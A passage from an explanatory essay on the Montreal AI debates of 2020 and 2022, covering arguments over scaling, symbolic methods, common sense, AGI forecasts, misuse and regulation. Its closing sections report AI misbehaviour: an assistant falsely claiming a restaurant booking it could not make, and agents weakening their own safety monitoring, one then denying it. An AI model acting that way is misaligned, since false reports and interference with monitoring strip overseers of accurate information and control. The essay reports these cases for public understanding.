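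So Sutton's agent also has knowledge of the world, but acquires it by acting. This gives him a partial answer to Pearl. An agent that gave the medicine to randomly chosen patients and not to others would soon discover whether it worked, whatever the hospital's old records suggested. The agent would still need further assumptions to say what would have happened to Anna, and there are many experiments nobody should let a machine run.

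### Marcus's reply and the evidence since

Marcus had already answered the essay in February 2020, in the paper listed as his contribution on Montreal.AI's reading list. He wrote that the successes Sutton cited came from "closed-ended" domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. The Apollo 13 astronauts faced an open-ended problem, he argued, when they were running out of clean air and had to improvise a filter. As an example of machine failure, he gave GPT-2 a prompt about what happens when someone breaks a glass bottle of toy soldiers, and it generated the reply that the soldiers "will probably follow you in there".

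The reply was wrong as a forecast. Conversation is about as open-ended as a task can be, and general methods with much more data and computing now handle it well. Choi's doubts about bigger models look too pessimistic for the same reason, although developers also changed how they trained the models. The success doesn't entirely support Sutton's view either, because language models learn from text that records much of what people know. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton objected that a language model has no goal, and so "there's no right thing to say". He has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

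Something like Marcus's distinction may still matter, however. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes a "jagged intelligence landscape" in modern AI, strong in some areas and weak in others, and lists common-sense and social reasoning among the things missing from its training.

Whether a task is closed probably matters less than whether its answer can be reliably checked. Nobody knew what a proof of VP ≠ VNP would look like, so finding one was not a closed task, but a computer could check every step of the AI-written proofs. Even the Apollo 13 filter can be partly checked, because engineers can build one and measure whether it cleans the air. There is no comparable test for a good interpretation of a news story.

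Sutton's theory suggests why checking matters. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. They can easily reward a correct calculation or a program that passes its tests, but writing a reward for good judgement is much harder. Any weakness on open-ended tasks may therefore come from a shortage of good rewards, so it doesn't show that people must build common sense into the machine.

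It is also hard to tell how large that weakness is because, as Mineault and colleagues find, AI benchmarks focus heavily on abilities that models have already mastered and leave common-sense and social reasoning largely unmeasured. This finding supports Choi's complaint about datasets, even if her forecast was too pessimistic.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on advances in AI's capabilities. If so, even a system with excellent common sense would change a hospital only as fast as its staff and rules allowed.

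Marcus still thinks developments in AI support his view. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. But ordinary software around a language model falls short of the built-in knowledge of causes that Pearl had in mind.

### The rest of the first panel

Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection ImageNet, took a view closer to Sutton's. She said that recognising objects had been the field's "north star" for years, and that one of the next should be building agents that learn by perceiving the world and acting in it. Luis Lamb argued for combining logic with neural networks, as he and d'Avila Garcez had in their paper.

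Robert Ness wanted to build machines that could answer Pearl's "If only?", according to the report that the Michael Dukakis Institute reprinted. His tool was probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes how events come about, including the role of chance, and the computer works backwards from what happened. In Anna's case, such a program would keep everything it had inferred about her, change only her treatment, and run again.

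Ken Stanley, then at OpenAI, was interested in evolution's ability to invent new things without end, which computers lack. He thought AI researchers had neglected the ways evolution does this, such as preserving variety and collecting "stepping stones" that may prove useful later. His recommended book has the subtitle *The Myth of the Objective*, so he probably doubted Sutton's definition of intelligence as the pursuit of one goal.

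### Neuroscience and psychology

Daniel Kahneman had the most to say about the first debate, because Bengio had used his terms "System 1" and "System 2". Many AI researchers treated deep learning as a machine version of System 1 and symbolic reasoning as System 2. In his talk, "System 1 is not non-symbolic", Kahneman argued, according to gigasquid, that human intuition includes much more than neural networks had at the time, such as a model of the world. If he was right, researchers could not get human-like thinking just by adding a reasoning module to a network that recognises patterns, because the network would still lack parts of human intuition.

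The written accounts contain very little about the other four speakers, and Synced covers the whole panel in one sentence. But the talk titles in Montreal.AI's programme show at least one disagreement. The neuroscientist Christof Koch spoke on "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI", while Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, spoke on "Leveraging neuro-technology for AI". Mineault and colleagues partly support both. They think AI lacks abilities that are hard to learn from human behaviour alone, which is a reason to study the brain, but they also find that the large neuroscience datasets mostly cover what AI can already do.

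Doris Tsao, who studies how monkeys' brains recognise faces, spoke about how the brain builds a model of the world. The psychologist Barbara Tversky, whose book *Mind in Motion* is about how action shapes thought, titled her talk "Thinking with the Body and the World". Judging by the titles, Tsao's subject was close to Kahneman's point about world models, and Tversky's was close to Li's case for agents that act.

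### Trust and the Gebru affair

Three weeks before the debate, Timnit Gebru left Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell had led the Ethical AI team. She had clashed with managers over a paper Mitchell had co-written about the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said it had fired her. She was one of the company's few Black scientists, and Kahn (2020) notes in *A.I. needs to get real* that chief executive Sundar Pichai tried to reassure employees about Google's commitment to diversity.

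Mitchell was still at Google when she spoke on the third panel. She said that she and Gebru had been trying to bring foresight into every stage of development by asking how a system might affect people before releasing it. She also warned of "bias laundering". Developers' values and prejudices enter a system through its training data, its design and the way they process its output, and people can then mistake the results for neutral because a machine produced them. She proposed including people with different backgrounds from the start.

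Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how people form beliefs, said that a biased system does direct harm, for example by rejecting a good job applicant, but also strengthens the biases of the people who use it. If an image search for "engineer" returns only men, some users will become slightly more confident that engineers are men, and that belief may affect decisions they make without a computer. Kidd thought such damage was probably irreparable in some cases, though Synced's report doesn't estimate the size of the effect. She called it "a terrifying time for ethics in AI" and took Gebru's case as proof that private companies would not support diversity. One case can't prove that about companies in general, but it did show how much researchers who study a company's products depend on its goodwill.

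Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics, treated trust in AI as a research problem. In the paper behind her talk, which Louis Bouchard summarises in *Third Wave of AI* (2021), she and her colleagues hoped to make AI more trustworthy by studying human abilities it lacked, such as common sense and causal reasoning. They also asked which abilities a machine would need for moral judgement, and how it should handle conflicting ethical theories. Mitchell and Kidd were more concerned with who builds and controls AI. Ryan Calo, the law professor, gave a talk subtitled "Not Just A Matter of Principles", which suggests he wanted rules with more force than a company's statement of ethics.

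The panel dealt mainly with harm from systems already in use, and with the power of a few companies over those systems and their critics. Nothing in the titles or published accounts mentions the use of AI as a weapon or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Sutton said that evening that an intelligent agent maximises "an arbitrary reward signal", but no account records anyone asking what a very capable agent would do if its designers chose the wrong signal.

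## What did the 2022 debate say about AGI and risk?

Marcus and Boucher held their third debate about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and speakers mentioned the chatbot throughout the evening. The speakers now included an economist, a member of the Canadian parliament and a consultant who had worked on detecting nuclear weapons programmes. The five panels covered cognition and neuroscience, common sense, architecture (how to design AI systems), ethics and morality, and policy and AI's net contribution to society.

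In *An epic AI Debate*, Marcus (2022) reports that no speaker thought current AI was anything like AGI. They disagreed about how much was missing and whether more of the same methods would supply it.

### What AGI still lacked

In his opening talk, Marcus named four gaps. He explained each in one line on his slides, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, which he reused the following May. The examples here are simplified.

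- Reasoning means drawing conclusions from what one knows. If the key is in the car and the car is in Toronto, then the key is in Toronto.
- Abstraction means grasping a rule apart from its examples, as a child who has learned to add can add numbers of any length.
- Compositionality means understanding a whole from its parts and their arrangement, so that "a red cube on a blue ball" differs from "a blue cube on a red ball".
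- Factuality means keeping a fairly reliable picture of the world. A system without one may cite a book that nobody wrote.

Some complaints on the list have held up better than others. The AI-written proofs of November 2026 largely refute the complaint about reasoning, at least in mathematics, and the work by McCoy and colleagues on roles and fillers weakens the complaint about compositionality. In his slides, Marcus also faulted language models for being unable to consult a source such as Wikipedia, which chatbots with web search now do routinely. False statements have been harder to eliminate. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus looked back on 2025 and could still complain that GPT-5 had not solved the problem.

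Chomsky raised a different objection. He accepted that deep learning was useful, but said it revealed nothing about the human mind because the systems "make no distinction between possible and impossible languages". For example, Chomsky thinks children could not learn in the normal way a language that forms questions by reversing every word in a sentence, because the mind has an innate structure that rules it out. If a network learns such a language as easily as English, it can't explain why human languages have the form they do. He added that a better network would make this problem worse, because it would also learn impossible languages better.

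VentureBeat connected this flaw with ChatGPT's factual errors, but the two problems are separate. A chatbot that never made a mistake could still be as good at impossible languages as at real ones. Chomsky's argument is therefore more about science than engineering, and a working AGI would not refute it.

Dileep George, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, argued against relying on scale, saying that a technology can keep improving as it gets bigger and still lose to one that works on a different principle. His example was the airship. He told the audience that the first aeroplane flew in 1903 and the first non-stop transatlantic flight took place in 1919, then asked them to guess the year of the Hindenburg disaster. It happened in 1937, so engineers were still building enormous passenger airships 34 years after the aeroplane was invented, and for a time airships had seemed to be ahead.

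The analogy shows that this can happen, but not which technology is the airship. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, pressed the sceptics on this. He said that each GPT model had fewer flaws than the one before and that the same playbook had fixed them each time, so why stop now? George denied that the flaws were fewer and said the question was how efficiently a method improves with scale. Yejin Choi replied that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest GPT-3 and owed its improvement to human feedback, on which OpenAI was rumoured to have spent more than $10 million.

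Choi was right that size alone did not explain ChatGPT. But Clune's broader confidence in the existing approach has held up better, since developers have kept using neural networks and added new kinds of training.

Several speakers wanted hybrid systems. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, was building one at his company Elemental Cognition. In his design, a language model proposes hypotheses, a store of explicit knowledge ranks them, and a reasoning program works through the best ones. This lets the system show why it reached its answer. Ferrucci found GPT-3 remarkable but "ultimately unsatisfying" because it gave only the output.

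Artur d'Avila Garcez made a similar case and added that hybrids could learn from less data and use less energy. He returned to the debate more than two years later in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, written with two colleagues (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025). They argue that greater scale has not produced AGI, and propose a cycle in which engineers extract rules from a network as it learns, reason about them formally, and put the results back into a smaller network. Their own system learned better than its rivals on five of seven data sets, which is a respectable result for a small system but doesn't show that the method would work in a model the size of ChatGPT.

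### The optimists and the 2030 bet

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning who directs the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought researchers already had the essential tools. According to Tiernan Ray's report for ZDNET, *Machines that think like humans*, he said that neural networks had solved much of what the panel was discussing, "at least in principle", many years earlier. For instance, researchers had built networks that used a second network to predict the consequences of an action, which amounts to a simple world model. When Francesca Rossi asked why current systems still lacked these abilities, Schmidhuber said the main reason was the cost of computing, which was falling.

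Clune's main interest was meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. A meta-learning system that learned chess would also improve its learning method, so that it could learn the next game faster. Clune wanted to apply this to the whole of AI research. He argued that researchers were building intelligence by hand, identifying hundreds of components and then trying to fit them together. He proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for better network designs, learning methods and training environments, and would use human data such as videos to get started. He cited evolution as evidence that a simple search can produce a mind. It is reasonable evidence that this is possible, but evolution took billions of years, so it gives little indication of how much time or computing power the algorithm would need.

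Clune estimated a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, the only probability any speaker gave in the published accounts. He defined AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". Marcus replied, "I'll take your bet."

Ray does not report a stake or odds. The odds matter because someone who puts the chance at 30% thinks AGI probably won't arrive in time. For a bet to be fair by Clune's estimate, Marcus would have to put up $70 against Clune's $30, since Clune would win $70 three times in ten and lose $30 seven times in ten. If Marcus put the chance at only 10%, he would expect to gain $20 on average from the same bet. If 2030 passes without AGI, that alone won't show Clune's forecast was bad.

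Two forecasts from November 2026 suggest how opinion has moved. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
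|---|---|---|---|
| Clune | December 2022 | AI can do more than half of economically valuable human work | 30% by 2030 |
| Marcus | Around the end of 2025 | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

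Clune's forecast sounded bold in 2022 but now looks moderate. Legg's probability is more than twice as high, for a date at least two years earlier. Erdil's median is much later, but it is for full automation, a far more demanding standard than half of all valuable work, so he could accept Clune's forecast without contradiction.

The clearest conflict is between Legg and Marcus, whose forecasts both run to the end of 2027. Marcus wrote that he doubted many people would publicly disagree with him. Legg did so within a year, though the two may define AGI differently.

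### The risks, and what became of them

Clune also worried more about AGI than most of the sceptics did. He thought the most serious danger was misuse by "unscrupulous actors", especially as language models became easier to train. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had worked at Google and Microsoft, expected AI to help people outside government disrupt elections. He called this "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns.

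Misuse has happened. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists a rise in phishing scams and a wave of computer break-ins in October that some called "Black October". It is hard to know how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. Marcus also mentions a security specialist at Anthropic who thinks the worst may last only a year or two.

Lee was just as worried about legitimate companies. He said he could imagine a technical remedy for the side effects of earlier technologies, but he saw no simple one for misinformation that a company aims at individuals for profit. A chatbot that knows a customer well could give whichever answer sells the product. New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3* (2022) quotes him blaming a "fundamental misalignment of interests" between large companies and the people who use their products. Marcus agreed. D'Avila Garcez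 feared for young democracies, and told Stevenson that AI could greatly increase the disinformation behind recent attacks on democracy in Brazil.

Marcus's 2026 list includes "wholesale disinformation" and fake pornography of real people. The European Union banned apps that make this kind of pornography, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). On manipulation, Marcus emphasises governments that subtly influence language models, whereas Lee had been thinking mainly of companies.

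The ethics panel disagreed about how to make AI behave well. Clune opposed programming explicit values into machines. He argued that nobody knows how to write ethics down, and that society will adopt the most powerful systems, which will be the ones that learn. He preferred to train AI with human feedback on an endless stream of examples and debates. Rossi replied that data alone could not supply values, and that people outside the system must be able to see what its values are. Ferrucci added that explaining a horrible decision afterward is not enough if nobody agreed on the values beforehand.

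Choi asked whose values these would be. Her team had built Delphi, a prototype that makes common-sense moral judgements, but she did not want one moral code for everyone. People can recognise questions on which others reasonably disagree, and she thought AI should be able to as well.

Developers largely followed Clune's approach, and human feedback became a standard part of training. Some companies also write and publish principles for their models, which is closer to what Rossi wanted. But these principles only partly address Choi's concern, because the company still decides which disagreements count.

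Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, worried about jobs. He imagined that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built robots that did all the work of ancient Greece. Nobody would need to work, but people would still have only the goods of the time, such as pottery and woven cloth. Living standards rise much further when machines help people do new things. Brynjolfsson thought technologists, business leaders and policymakers all had incentives to replace workers instead, and that doing so would push down wages and concentrate economic power. He called this the "Turing Trap". So far the damage to employment has been limited, and even Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, writes that the effects "have been more modest than some people expected".

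Anja Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council called AI a "story about power" and asked who gets to decide how it develops. She said that people who spoke up were "gaslighted and pushed back and bullied", which recalls the argument over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google two years earlier. Evidence since then on the concentration of power in AI is mixed. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus reports falling prices, more competition and scarce profits. But he also cites a report that one family of Anthropic's models cost $10 billion to develop, which almost no one else can afford.

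Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian MP, was among the speakers most worried about how politicians would handle AGI. She had watched a bill on blockchain technology turn into a "partisan exercise" and feared the same for AGI. She said governments react too slowly, and that work on AGI "needed to start yesterday". Angela Sheffield, of the consulting firm Raft, said policymakers could not do much with the news that AGI was still some way off. She said they needed a specific proposal for a specific problem, "something to throw darts at".

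In the United States, they now have many bills to target. According to the title of an article that Marcus co-wrote in May 2026, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, there are 1,200 AI bills and no good way to test any of them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law, so Rempel Garner's fear about speed has proved well founded. One has only one Republican backer, so her fear about partisanship may prove well founded too.

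### Losing control of AI

Neither Ray's long report nor Marcus's summary of each talk records anyone discussing AI that escapes human control. Clune came closest when he said that "we need to align AI's ethics and values with our own", but he stressed the danger of bad people using AI. Rempel Garner asked governments to imagine a world in which humans are no longer "the apex of mastery". Lee told students to invent "the circuit breaker" as well as the electricity, though he meant harmful side effects in general.

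The omission is understandable, since most of the speakers thought current systems were far from general intelligence, but it soon looked dated. In March 2023, three months after the debate, Bengio and Marcus signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That summer, Bengio argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI poses an existential threat. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes one such concern as the possibility that people could "lose control of powerful AIs". Max Tegmark took Bengio's side, and Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun opposed them. LeCun had been Bengio's ally on deep learning, so views on AI risk did not follow the old division between supporters of neural networks and supporters of symbolic methods.

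In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Its main project is a system that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. He explained his worry about goals that October in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025). An AI system first learns to imitate human writing, then learns from rewards when people approve of its behaviour, but people can approve of an answer that only looks right. He described an experiment in which an AI assistant had to book a table at a full restaurant. It reported that the table was reserved, because that was the answer its user wanted.

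This is a serious problem for Clune's proposal to teach values through human feedback, because the method may teach a system to please the people judging it. It also addresses a question Sutton left open in 2020, when he described an agent that maximises "an arbitrary reward signal". Bengio did not think AI had to surpass people first. In the same interview, he judged its reasoning and planning to be far below an average person's. AI's advances in mathematics have since made that assessment out of date.

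In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents interfered with one means of human control, though they did not escape that control in the sense that Bengio fears most.

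Marcus still has a low opinion of the technology. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) summarizes his belief that generative AI is "simply too flawed to be transformative". In November 2026 he granted that there is "an argument that things are improving", but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

He can consistently call AI too flawed to matter much and still fear some of its harms, since an unreliable chatbot that millions of people trust can spread many errors. Hacking is harder to fit into his view, because breaking into a well-defended computer takes skill. The more AI contributed to the attacks on his list, the less convincing it is to say that AI doesn't work.

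Marcus has been consistent on regulation. In *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), PBS News interviewed him on 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump and signed voluntary commitments. Marcus had asked for more than promises in May 2023, when he testified to the US Senate beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In slides from that month, he proposed a national AI agency in each country, an international one, audits of systems already in use, and government approval before any wide release, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new medicines.
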